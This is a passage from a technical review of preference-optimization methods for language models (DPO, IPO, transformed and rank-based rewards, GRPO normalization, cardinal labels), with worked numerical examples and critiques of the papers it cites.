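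Shared parameters can also spread the problem. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) covers a Bradley-Terry model with a home-advantage parameter. If one group of teams plays all its matches against the rest at home and wins them all, the best estimate of the home advantage is infinite. Similarly, a reward model's weight on a feature such as length could become infinite if the longer response won every comparison.

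Whether sharing keeps gaps finite depends on the number of features. A weighted sum of d features can usually rank about 2d randomly labeled records correctly, so a network whose last layer has 4,096 features could fit about 8,000 random labels with that layer alone, and more by adjusting its other layers. Large networks can memorize many of the labels that ought to limit one another. How much they do this in an ordinary training run can't be predicted from theory.

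### Evidence from language models

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) provides the most direct measurements. It compares DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss like IPO's by using each to train T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model, to summarize forum posts. Training started from a version already tuned on human summaries, and a larger model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, judged the resulting summaries against that version's.

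Summary quality improved at a similar rate under both losses at first and peaked at roughly 2,000 steps with each. It then collapsed under the logistic loss but stayed near its peak under the squared loss.

At the end of training, DPO had raised the log-odds of the preferred summary over the rejected one by an average of 73, compared with 4.7 for the squared loss. With DPO's β of 0.1, that is an implicit reward gap of about 7.3, which implies that only about one labeller in 1,500 would disagree with a given label. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with one another more than a quarter of the time, so a gap this large almost certainly reflects memorized labels rather than real agreement.

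Some of the difference between 73 and 4.7 may come from β, because Agarwal and colleagues tuned β separately for each loss and show the squared loss at β = 0.5. However, they saw little difference between values of β for the squared loss, and the logistic loss did best at 0.1.

They also connect the size of the gap to how well training works. Their bound on the distance between the learned policy and its target gets worse as the loss becomes flatter, because a small remaining error in the loss can then correspond to a large error in the policy. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while the logistic loss flattens exponentially as the gap widens. In the final batches of DPO training, the logistic loss's estimated curvature was 0.00066, compared with 2 for the squared loss.

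The probabilities of both summaries fell, and the gap grew because the rejected one's fell faster. For example, a gap of 73 could arise if the log-probability of the preferred summary dropped by 50 and that of the rejected one by 123. The lost probability goes to text outside the comparisons, which the labels give no direct information about. A growing gap doesn't explain the collapse by itself, since the policy could have widened it by making the preferred summaries more likely. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the loss of probability caused the collapse, but they didn't test this separately. Fisch and colleagues describe the same pattern in DPO, where even the probabilities of preferred responses sometimes go to zero.

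These results support both the critique and the reply about early stopping. The gaps grew far larger than the labellers' agreement could justify, and stopping at 2,000 steps would have avoided the collapse. But then the number of steps controls how far the policy moves, which β was supposed to control. The DPO loss is also no guide to when to stop, because it can keep falling while the summaries get worse. Agarwal and colleagues found the peak only by having another model judge the output.

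The reply about underfitting is weaker, because explicit reward models overfit too. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, find that reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss generalize poorly to unseen inputs. They attribute this mainly to excessive variation in the size of the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the last layer combines in a weighted sum to produce a score. A network can therefore widen the gap between two scores by making these numbers larger, without learning anything new about how the two responses differ. Hong, Tang and Wang likewise describe predicted probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models.

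None of this shows that reward models overfit as badly as DPO, and in Shi and colleagues' tests, reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards. Underfitting may well protect RLHF to some degree, but developers can't rely on it.

Even when reward gaps are finite, a policy can drift away from its data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) studies overoptimization, in which a language model gets worse as training continues. It describes a model that overfits errors in an offline reward model and drifts away from preferred responses that the data cover. The KL penalty does little to prevent this when β is small, because errors in the reward gap then have a large effect on the policy's odds.

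## Bounded and rank-only replacements for the raw score

Azar and colleagues argue that near-unanimous pairs cause trouble because log-odds have no upper limit. Several methods therefore train the policy on a different number. IPO uses win rates, which lie between 0 and 1. A log-sigmoid transformation compresses high scores and leaves low ones almost unchanged. Rank-based methods keep the order of the responses and discard the distances between them. But a policy has to give each response a definite probability, so all of these methods replace the old gaps between responses with new ones.

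### The IPO loss

IPO rewards a response y for its average win rate w(y), the probability that a labeller prefers it to a rival drawn from μ. For any policy, let

h(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)).

This is the log of the factor by which the policy multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses. The usual exponential formula then says that the best policy satisfies

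h(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′))/β.

Azar and colleagues turn this equation into a loss by squaring the difference between its two sides and averaging over pairs from μ. The win rates are unknown, so they replace w(y) − w(y′) with the label I, which is 1 if the labeller preferred y and 0 otherwise. This changes the loss only by a constant, provided that the two responses in each pair are independent draws from μ. For a single pair, the label's average is p(y ≻ y′), not the difference in win rates. But h is a term for y minus a term for y′, and each response's term is multiplied by the labels from all its comparisons, so the labels affect the average loss only through each response's overall win rate.

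One can read each record as a win for y_w, with I = 1, or as a defeat for y_l, with I = 0. Writing h for h(y_w, y_l), the average of the two squared errors is

½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

The last term is constant, so the IPO loss for one record is

(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β))².

Training moves h towards 1/(2β). If h is already above that value, the loss pushes it back down, even though the policy favours the labelled winner. DPO's loss, by contrast, keeps falling as h grows.

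Multiplying the square by β gives βh² − h plus a constant. As the gap h widens, the −h term lowers the loss at a constant rate and the βh² term raises it at an increasing rate. The two rates are equal at h = 1/(2β).

### What happens to a unanimous pair

Suppose there are only two responses, y₁ and y₂, the reference model and μ each produce them with equal probability, and everyone prefers y₁. If a response counts as winning half its comparisons with itself, y₁ has a win rate of 0.75 and y₂ has 0.25. The difference is 0.5, so the best policy gives y₁ with probability σ(1/(2β)). This is 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1. DPO's optimum gives y₁ every time at all three values of β.

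If a share p of labellers prefers y₁, their records raise h and the other records lower it, so h settles at (p − 0.5)/β. The table compares the factors by which the two methods multiply the reference model's odds.

| Share preferring y₁ | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.11 | 58 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.49 | 3.5 billion | 55 |
| 99% | 99 | 1.63 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 134 |
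| 100% | infinite | 1.65 | infinite | 148 |

With more responses, the difference between two win rates can approach 1, so the multiplier can approach exp(1/β) but can't exceed it. The cap is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 it is about 3 × 10⁴³, which is too large to restrain the policy in practice. IPO ensures that some β will keep the policy near the reference model, but the developer still has to choose one that does.

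The same β also has different effects in IPO and DPO. Near an even split, log-odds rise four times as fast as p does, so IPO at β = 0.1 behaves roughly like DPO at β = 0.4. The difference is larger for lopsided pairs.

### Win rates are still cardinal

IPO changes what the gaps measure, but the policy still depends on their sizes. For example, cubing every win rate would change the policy even though it preserves the order of the responses.

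A bounded gap also doesn't measure strength of preference. In the earlier example, 99% of people preferred a reply with "please" and 60% rejected a reply that helped with a grave wrong. Under Bradley–Terry, omitting "please" counted 11 times as much as helping with the wrong. Under IPO it counts 4.9 times as much, which is an improvement, but helping with the wrong should count more. At β = 0.1, the IPO policy helps with the wrong in 27% of replies.

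Win rates also depend on which responses they are measured against. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and μ contains only those two responses, in equal proportion. Their win rates are 0.55 and 0.45, so at β = 0.1 IPO multiplies A's odds against B by 2.7. Adding an equally common third response that A and B each beat 99% of the time shrinks the difference in win rates to 0.067 and the multiplier to 1.9, even though 60% of people still prefer A to B.

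If pairs don't come from independent draws, IPO can reverse an order just as Bradley–Terry fitting can. In the earlier case, 60% prefer A to B, 70% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. If labellers hardly ever compare A with B, IPO fits gaps of 0.2/β for A over C and 0.4/β for B over C, which puts B ahead of A.

IPO's target is 1/(2β) for every record, whether the losing response lacked a full stop or contained a dangerous dosage. The effective target varies only when records disagree. If 80 of 100 people prefer B to A, for example, the targets average to 0.3/β. With one label per pair and a model flexible enough to fit each record separately, every winner's odds over the loser rise by the same factor, which is 148 at β = 0.1. This is much better than an infinite factor, but it contains no information about win rates. To learn those, IPO needs similar pairs to share parameters as much as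 a reward model does.

### Compressing the top of the scale

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) keep the reward model and change its scores before training the policy. They start from the Bayesian reading, on which the reward should be the log-probability of a definite event. Their event is that a labeller prefers the response to a chosen reference response. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-probability of this event is

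u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the reference response's score. The subtraction is essential. Raw scores may contain any constant for each prompt, and the constant would no longer cancel after a curved transformation.

| Win rate against the reference response | Raw score minus reference score | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −6.91 | −6.91 |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.61 |
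| 50% | 0 | −0.69 |
| 99% | 4.60 | −0.010 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | −0.001 |

Wang and colleagues compare two responses that beat the reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and β = 1, the policy multiplies the odds of the better one by about 10. With transformed scores, it multiplies them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can tell two such responses apart, so raw scores would let noise change the odds tenfold. At β = 0.1, the two multipliers are about 11 billion and 1.09.

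The transformed score has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit. Moving from a win rate of 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds by about 10 with either score. If everyone prefers the reference response to another response, the other response's transformed score is minus infinity, and the policy never produces it at any β. The transformation therefore removes the unanimity problem only for responses that always win. One could defend this, since never giving the worst responses is less worrying than always giving one favourite. But with few labels, some of the excluded responses will have lost every comparison by chance.

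The choice of reference response determines where the compression begins. Suppose three responses have raw scores of 0, 2 and 4, and β is 0.1. The policy multiplies the odds of the best response against the middle one by about 3 if the worst is the reference response, and by 1.7 million if the best is. Wang and colleagues recommend a reference response that is good but that the model can achieve. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they estimated the 85th percentile of the scores of the supervised model's own responses to the prompt.

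The transformation also changes how scores for different qualities add up. Suppose one response beats the reference response 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their summed log-odds are equal, so raw scores give neither an advantage. If the two judgements are independent, the chance of being good on both is 81% for the first response and 45% for the second. Summing the transformed scores reproduces this difference, and at β = 1 the policy multiplies the balanced response's odds relative to the other by 1.8.

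Wang and colleagues tested the method on PaLM-2-XXS, an instruction-tuned model from Google's PaLM 2 family, using 220-million-parameter reward models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained policies with PPO at several values of β. Policies trained on transformed scores scored higher than those trained on raw scores at every level of KL divergence, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2. They also relied less on shortcuts that the reward models scored highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to see a professional. When the team trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, the advantage was largest at high divergence, where policies trained on raw scores got worse.

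Subtracting the reference score alone changed nothing, as the theory predicts, and applying the log-sigmoid alone hurt performance. The results are from 2024 and from a model family that Google has since replaced, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of any gain today.

Rewards can also be bounded both above and below. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to give each response a probability distribution over a finite set of ratings. The predicted probability that one response is preferred is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution exceeds one drawn from the other's. Fitting a unanimous preference therefore doesn't require an infinite reward gap. But a model certain that two responses rate 9 and 1 predicts the same unanimous preference as a model certain that they rate 6 and 5, so comparisons alone don't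 determine how far apart the ratings should be. The method improved accuracy on reward-model benchmarks by 2.9% to 7.4%, but accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so these gains can't show whether the distances between ratings are right.

### Choosing by rank alone

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the reference model produces three responses with equal probability and n is 4. The procedure returns the worst response only if all four draws produce it, which has probability (1/3)⁴, or about 0.01. It returns the middle response if no draw produces the best and at least one produces the middle, which has probability (2/3)⁴ − (1/3)⁴, or about 0.19. It returns the best response with the remaining probability, about 0.80.

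These figures are the same for scores of 0, 1 and 2 as for 0, 1 and 10, although the two sets produce very different policies under a KL penalty with β = 1.

Best-of-four still makes the middle response 15 times as likely as the worst, and the best 4.3 times as likely as the middle. RLHF at β = 1 would produce the same policy from reward gaps of 2.7 and 1.5. These gaps follow from n and from how often the reference model gives each response, and the labellers' majorities affect only the order of the responses.

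Best-of-n depends on the sizes of score differences when it ranks responses by the sum of two scores. An increasing transformation of a single score never changes which response ranks highest, but transforming two scores before adding them can. Wang and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 191 samples, ranking responses by the sum of a helpfulness and a harmlessness score. Transforming the scores before adding them gave better results here too, without any reinforcement learning that could have confounded the comparison.

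### Quantile rewards

Quantile rewards apply a similar idea during training. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces a response's score with the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. A response that outscores 70% of them gets a reward of 0.7, regardless of the margin.

This has a practical benefit. DPO works with pairs because nobody can compute the normalizer Z. But if the scores vary continuously, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so

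Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/β) dq = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

Training can then fit β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) to the response's quantile minus β log Z, one response at a time. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that with normally distributed raw scores, a usable estimate of Z at β = 0.1 would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

The formula also limits how much the probability of any response can increase. At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200 and exp(1/β) is about 22,000, so the best response becomes at most ten times as likely as under the reference model. Matrenok and colleagues describe the resulting policy as approximating best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1, which is 11 here. About 69% of best-of-11 answers come from the top tenth of the reference model's responses, compared with 63% for the quantile policy.

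A response's quantile is also its win rate against the reference model's responses if the higher score always wins. For three equally likely responses, the quantile rewards are 1/3, 2/3 and 1 whether the scores are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 1, 10. The optimal policy at β = 1 produces the responses 23%, 32% and 45% of the time. IPO produces the same policy if all labellers rank the responses in that order.

The gap between two responses' quantiles is therefore the share of the reference model's responses that fall between them. That share has no obvious connection to how much better one response is than the other. Suppose a reply with a dangerous dosage is at quantile 0.001 and a clumsy but safe one is at 0.011. At β = 0.1, both become roughly 2,000 times rarer than under the reference model, which limits the harm, but the odds between them change by only about 10%.

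Matrenok and colleagues trained versions of Llama 8B and Mistral 7B on two datasets and compared their quantile method with three others, including DPO and REBEL, which fits the policy to raw reward differences. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses, the quantile method's length-adjusted win rate was 4 to 10 percentage points higher than REBEL's in all four settings. It was 2 to 10 points higher than DPO's in three settings and level with DPO's in the fourth.

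This doesn't show that quantiles beat raw gaps, because REBEL also differs by training on pairs. The quantiles were also very coarse. The team compared each response with three responses from the reference model on one dataset and only one on the other, where the estimated quantile was therefore either 0 or 1. Training seems to have needed little more information than whether a response was better than the model's usual output.

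### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO's normalization falls between raw scores and ranks. It removes the scale of the rewards in a group but keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between them. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) also discards those relative sizes, replacing the normalized rewards with evenly spaced ranks from 2 for the best response to −2 for the worst.

| Rewards in the group | GRPO | GOPO |
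|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 |
| 0, 1, 2, 30 | −0.66, −0.58, −0.50, 1.73 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 |

In the last row, GRPO pushes the second-best response down because the best one is so far ahead, while GOPO pushes it up.

Within one prompt, removing the scale does little harm. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that in large groups, dividing by the standard deviation rescales the gradient without changing its direction. The division matters more across prompts. Each prompt has its own standard deviation, so a prompt whose responses barely differ in reward gets as much influence as one whose responses differ widely. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan routes for vehicles, describes the division as a hidden weight on each group. It finds this weighting helpful for tasks with a single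 aim, such as mathematics, but warns that it can distort training when the sizes of rewards express priorities.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from product recommendation, where the reward is the share of people who named an item on the model's list. Suppose only one list in a group of eight earns a reward. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives that list a normalized reward of 2.65, whether all 40 people named the item or only one did. In one run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. In a different model, controlling the length of the lists made training stable, and dividing by the standard deviation helped. The paper therefore treats the amplification of a single person's vote as a worst case.

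Subtracting the group's mean causes none of this. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that only the division changes the objective. The division's effect can also vary irregularly with group size. In a calculation with a bonus for diverse answers, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) finds that the division shifts the balance between two answers by up to 0.19. Trained 9-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of the predicted balance.

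Choi and colleagues favor ranks because reward models learn from comparisons, which they argue makes the order of the scores more reliable than the distances between them. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO and GOPO and had GPT-5 judge the outputs at matching training steps. With the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on chat. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps.

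Some of this speed may come from larger gradients rather than from ignoring distances. With eight responses per prompt, GOPO's advantages have a mean square of 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO's. Choi and colleagues link the larger gradients to a faster rise in KL divergence. Comparing the methods at equal divergence, or with GRPO's advantages scaled up to match, would separate the two explanations.

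Ranks also don't show whether a whole group is good or bad. If all eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, training on their quality ranks still penalizes half of them. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026), which also trains on ranks within a group, calls this a critical misalignment. It clips each response's advantage, which is its reward relative to the group, so that training doesn't penalize correct answers.

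### DPO and IPO on language models

In theory, β should have no effect on DPO when each pair has one label, but it should still affect IPO. In practice, it affects DPO too. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) trained DPO models with β between 0.05 and 5 and found weaker alignment at larger values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with β at 0.05, and the model ended its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself. Raising β to 0.2 solved the problem. Neither result contradicts the theory, which concerns the optimum, and the second paper generally kept the model from the first pass over the data. But the results show that a developer can still use β to restrain an ordinary DPO run.

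Whether IPO trains better models is less clear. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) still lists it among the popular relatives of DPO. Matrenok and colleagues left it out of their tests, partly because well-tuned DPO had beaten most of its rivals in the experiments reported with SimPO, another variant. In the comparison by Agarwal and colleagues, a squared loss like IPO's did better, but mainly after the point where a developer would have stopped training.

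*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that IPO outperformed DPO when online versions of both were used to train a 770-million-parameter model to summarize news articles. At each step, the policy wrote two new summaries, and a separate preference model estimated the probability that people would prefer one to the other. The team tried β at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10, picked the best checkpoint for each method and repeated the training with three random seeds. With PaLM 2 as the judge, IPO's summaries beat DPO's 60.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points across pairs of runs. Against a common baseline trained by reinforcement learning, IPO won 79.1% of comparisons and DPO won 72.7%.

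This advantage is real, but it is probably not the one the critique of DPO predicts. The preference model supplied probabilities instead of single labels, and the loss weighted both possible outcomes by those probabilities. If the model estimates an 80% chance that one response is preferred, DPO's target is a reward gap of log 4, not infinity. Picking the best checkpoint also protects DPO from overtraining. Another explanation, from Calandriello and colleagues, is that online IPO seeks a policy that no other policy beats once the KL penalty is counted, while online DPO generally doesn't. Nash learning from human feedback has the same goal as online IPO.

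They also found that the two methods scored about the same at small β, but IPO's score fell much faster as β grew. They take this as confirmation that IPO regularizes more strongly. But part of the difference arises because the two losses scale β differently. For nearly even pairs, DPO at β = 10 penalizes the policy about as much as IPO does at β = 2.5, so a fair test would compare them at equal KL divergence.

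## Asking people how much better a response is

Bounded and rank-based rewards use labels that record only which response won. Another remedy is to keep cardinal rewards and collect the information they need by asking people how much better the winning response is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue for this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, starting with a proof that choices alone aren't enough.

### The impossibility theorem

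Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only ordinal labels can pick the most preferred feasible model for every possible preference and every feasible set. The preferences are between whole models, not single responses. A model is feasible if it stays close enough to the reference model and the network can represent it.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better response to the second. Two developers agree on both judgements, but one cares more about the first prompt and prefers model 1 overall, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Their ordinal labels are identical, so any algorithm using only these labels, however many are collected, picks the same model for both developers and is wrong for one of them.

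For example, suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has better spelling and style on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each of B's improvements is worth 0.2, A is far better.

If every model were feasible, the developer could choose one that gives the best response to each prompt. The theorem matters when improving one answer makes another worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during a DPO run and found that the loss on 27% of them was higher than at the start, which they take as evidence of such trade-offs. Disagreement among labelers may explain some of these increases, because even a policy that fitted the majority's preferences perfectly would do worse on held-out labels from the minority.

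The theorem also assumes that labellers always pick the response they prefer. If they sometimes picked the other one, with the same spread of noise for every pair, choice frequencies would distinguish the two developers and the proof would fail. But the proof works again if the noise can differ between prompts. For example, people choose the better response 73% of the time when the utility difference and the noise scale are both 5, and also when they are both 1, so no number of comparisons could tell these two cases apart.

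Whitfill and Slocum object to Bradley–Terry because how often people prefer one response to another can misrepresent how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone rejects an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone rejects dangerously wrong health advice, so the model gives the two corrections equal weight.

### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labellers for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They prefer money to a rating scale because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas the points on a rating scale have no fixed size. A reward model then learns by minimizing the squared difference between its reward gap and the stated amount w.

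In cardinal DPO, the implicit reward takes the place of the reward model. If h is again the log of the factor by which the policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the winner against the loser, the loss for one record is

(βh − w)².

This loss is lowest at h = w/β, so a single label no longer pushes the gap towards infinity. If every w were 0.5, it would be the IPO loss multiplied by β². Cardinal DPO is therefore IPO with a target that varies by pair.

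Two examples from the dataset show how much the target can vary. For a question about common data structures, one response gave a full answer and the other was only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, and the stated amount was 6.34. For a question about the term "nuclear family", both responses were accurate but one was more formal and informative, and the stated amount was 0.13. With these amounts as targets and β at 1, the policy would multiply the winner's odds by 567 in the first case and by 1.14 in the second.

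Whitfill and Slocum prove that if the data cover every pair of responses and a dollar is always worth the same amount of utility, maximizing the fitted reward selects the most preferred feasible model. They also show that preferences between models determine the rewards up to a constant for each prompt and one multiplier shared by all prompts. That is enough for a developer who sets a single KL limit, but one who fixes β still has to decide how many dollars a unit of KL divergence is worth. In their experiments, they rescaled the dollar amounts to match the standard deviation of the gaps from Bradley–Terry models.

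Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 judgements of response pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots. The five labellers were a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, and each training pair has a label from only one of them. They reported that stating an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than just choosing a response. On a small separate set, labellers agreed about 67% of the time, though the paper doesn't say whether this refers to their choices or their amounts.

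### Do the amounts contradict Bradley–Terry?

Whitfill and Slocum plot the stated amounts and find that they cluster more tightly and have thinner tails than a logistic distribution. They take this as evidence against Bradley–Terry, which they believe implies that the amounts follow a logistic distribution.

The logistic distribution in Bradley–Terry describes how judgements of one pair vary around its true gap, not how true gaps vary from pair to pair. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) derives it from independent Gumbel noise in the two responses' scores. Every pair in a dataset could have a true gap of exactly 1, and Bradley–Terry could still predict every choice probability correctly. Testing whether the noise is logistic would require many judgements of the same pair, but the training data contain only one per pair.

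Whitfill and Slocum also trained one model with DPO on the choices and another with cardinal DPO on the amounts, then compared each model's implicit reward gaps with held-out amounts. The cardinal model's mean squared error was 56% lower, though this figure depends on the units. They matched the spread of the amounts to Bradley–Terry gaps for training, but they don't say whether they rescaled DPO's gaps before measuring the error. If DPO's gaps were much more spread out than the amounts, its error would be large even if it ranked the improvements perfectly by importance.

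Even with equal spreads, the comparison favours cardinal DPO, because training on squared error makes a model predict smaller gaps when the amounts are hard to predict. For example, if both methods' gaps have a correlation of 0.2 with the held-out amounts, all three average zero, and DPO's gaps have the same variance as the amounts, then DPO's mean squared error is 1.6 times that variance. Cardinal DPO can reduce its error to 0.96 times the variance by shrinking its predictions. That is 40% lower, even though its gaps are no more closely correlated with the amounts than DPO's. If the spreads match and the correlation is positive, shrinkage alone can't cut the error by more than half, so a 56% reduction would then reflect some real information. Comparing the two correlations would have been a fairer test.

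### The three training experiments

In the most direct experiment, labellers chose which of two models they preferred. The models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could compare them as a whole. For each prompt, labellers also chose the better response and rated how much better it was. DPO and cardinal DPO then used these per-prompt labels to set the weight of each model in a mixture. A method succeeded if it gave more weight to the model the labeller preferred overall. In 401 trials, cardinal DPO succeeded 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%.

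The two methods favoured different models in 48 trials. Cardinal DPO succeeded in 44 of these and DPO in 16, including 12 ties where the labeller was indifferent between the models and both methods counted as successful. Without the ties, cardinal DPO was right 32 times and DPO four times. This is good evidence that asking people how much better a response is provides information about trade-offs that their choices lack. However, Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the labelling setup and expanded the one with promising results, which may have exaggerated the advantage. The experiment also shows that ordinal labels usually suffice when models differ on so few prompts.

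The next experiment used full-scale training with a reward model in place of the labellers. For each pair of responses from UltraFeedback, a large public dataset, cardinal DPO received the exact reward gap and DPO received only its sign. Each method trained a copy of Mistral-7B, and the same reward model scored the results. Cardinal DPO's gain in mean reward over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's. It also had a higher reward after 2,000 steps than DPO had after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that asking people how much better a response is would be worthwhile even if it cost ten times as much as asking only which is better.

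That conclusion depends on noiseless labels, which people can't provide. Such labels also put DPO at a disadvantage, because they always favor the response with the higher reward, so DPO can't learn how large the reward gaps are from how often the lower-reward response is preferred.

The "ground truth" also comes partly from comparisons. It is a Skywork reward model, from a family trained on binary choices, which Whitfill and Slocum then tuned on CardinalPrefs. The experiment shows that a method given exact rewards maximizes them better than a method given only their order. This would also be true if the rewards measured agreement between people instead of strength of preference.

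The last experiment trained the same base model on the real labels. The table shows how often each method's implicit reward ranked the preferred response higher in held-out pairs, and each method's win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response first | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
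| Same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern is consistent with cardinal DPO giving up some stylistic improvements for more important ones. But the differences are small, and the paper gives error bars only for the experiment with three prompts. Whitfill and Slocum describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more wins, which is an increase of 2.1 percentage points. The two models scored about the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

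The first row is a bigger concern, since both methods barely beat chance. Accuracy also varies so widely with β that it is hard to know how much of the difference between them at β = 0.1 comes from the labels. At β = 0.01, cardinal DPO ranked 65% of held-out pairs correctly and DPO ranked 50%. At β = 0.25, both ranked only 34% correctly, worse than chance.

### Whose money, and is it real?

The labellers never had to pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum would have preferred real payments, but they cite experimental economics research that often finds stated and paid amounts to be fairly similar. Exaggerating everything by the same factor would do no harm, because the unit is arbitrary, but exaggerating some things more than others would matter. Suppose labellers triple the amount they would pay to avoid an offensive remark, because they want to seem considerate, but accurately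 state what they would pay to avoid a factual error. Training would then give offensive remarks three times the weight they should have relative to errors.

It is also unclear what the labellers are valuing. A labeller judging the answer to a stranger's medical question doesn't need the answer, so they have to imagine what it would be worth to the person who asked. Labellers also earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which gave them a reason to state the amount they thought others would state.

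Combining amounts from several people requires a common scale. A dollar may mean less to a rich labeller than to a poor one, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation. They justify this with their result that multiplying the rewards by a constant changes nothing. But that result applies only when all the rewards are multiplied by the same constant, and their method uses a different one for each labeller.

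Dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation assumes that all labellers care equally about the differences they judge. This could be badly wrong if they judge different prompts. Suppose one labeller gets medical questions and states amounts of up to $50, while another gets poems and states amounts of up to $1. After the division, a typical medical correction counts about as much as a typical improvement to a poem, which is the mistake the amounts were meant to prevent. Whitfill and Slocum say they aim to satisfy only the developer's preferences. That avoids the problem in theory, but their labels still come from five people. A developer could reduce the problem by giving all labellers some of the same pairs and using those to calibrate their scales.

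### Grades and margins

Some developers already collect a coarser measure of strength. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked labellers whether the preferred response was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. It then trained its reward models with the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m),

where the margin m is larger for higher grades.

The margin pushes the scores further apart, but with only one label for a pair, there is still no finite gap that minimizes the loss. When labels conflict, the fitted gap depends on both the size of the majority and the margin. If 80 of 100 people prefer B to A and every record has a margin of 1, the fitted gap is 2.15, compared with 1.39 without a margin. With a margin of 3, it is 4.10. Neither 2.15 nor 4.10 equals the log-odds of the choice or the strength of preference that labellers reported.

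Meta's results give some support to the idea that agreement reflects strength of preference. Its helpfulness reward model predicted the labellers' choice for 80.7% of helpfulness test pairs graded "significantly better", compared with 67.5%, 60.9% and 54.7% for the three lower grades. Labellers also agreed with one another more often when the responses were clearly different. So people choose more consistently, on average, when they report a stronger preference, although a spelling error can be an exception.

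Meta later dropped the margin because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it helped less as the data grew.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested another way to use grades. They multiplied each record's loss by its grade, so a "much better" pair, with a grade of 3, counts as much as three "slightly better" pairs. If the 80 people who prefer B find it much better and the 20 who prefer A find it slightly better, the fitted gap is log(240/20), or 2.48. A unanimous pair still has no finite best gap. But when the same parameters can't fit every pair well, this loss gives priority to the stronger preferences. The impossibility theorem shows that ordinal labels can't do this. The method assumes that "much better" is exactly three times as strong as "slightly better".

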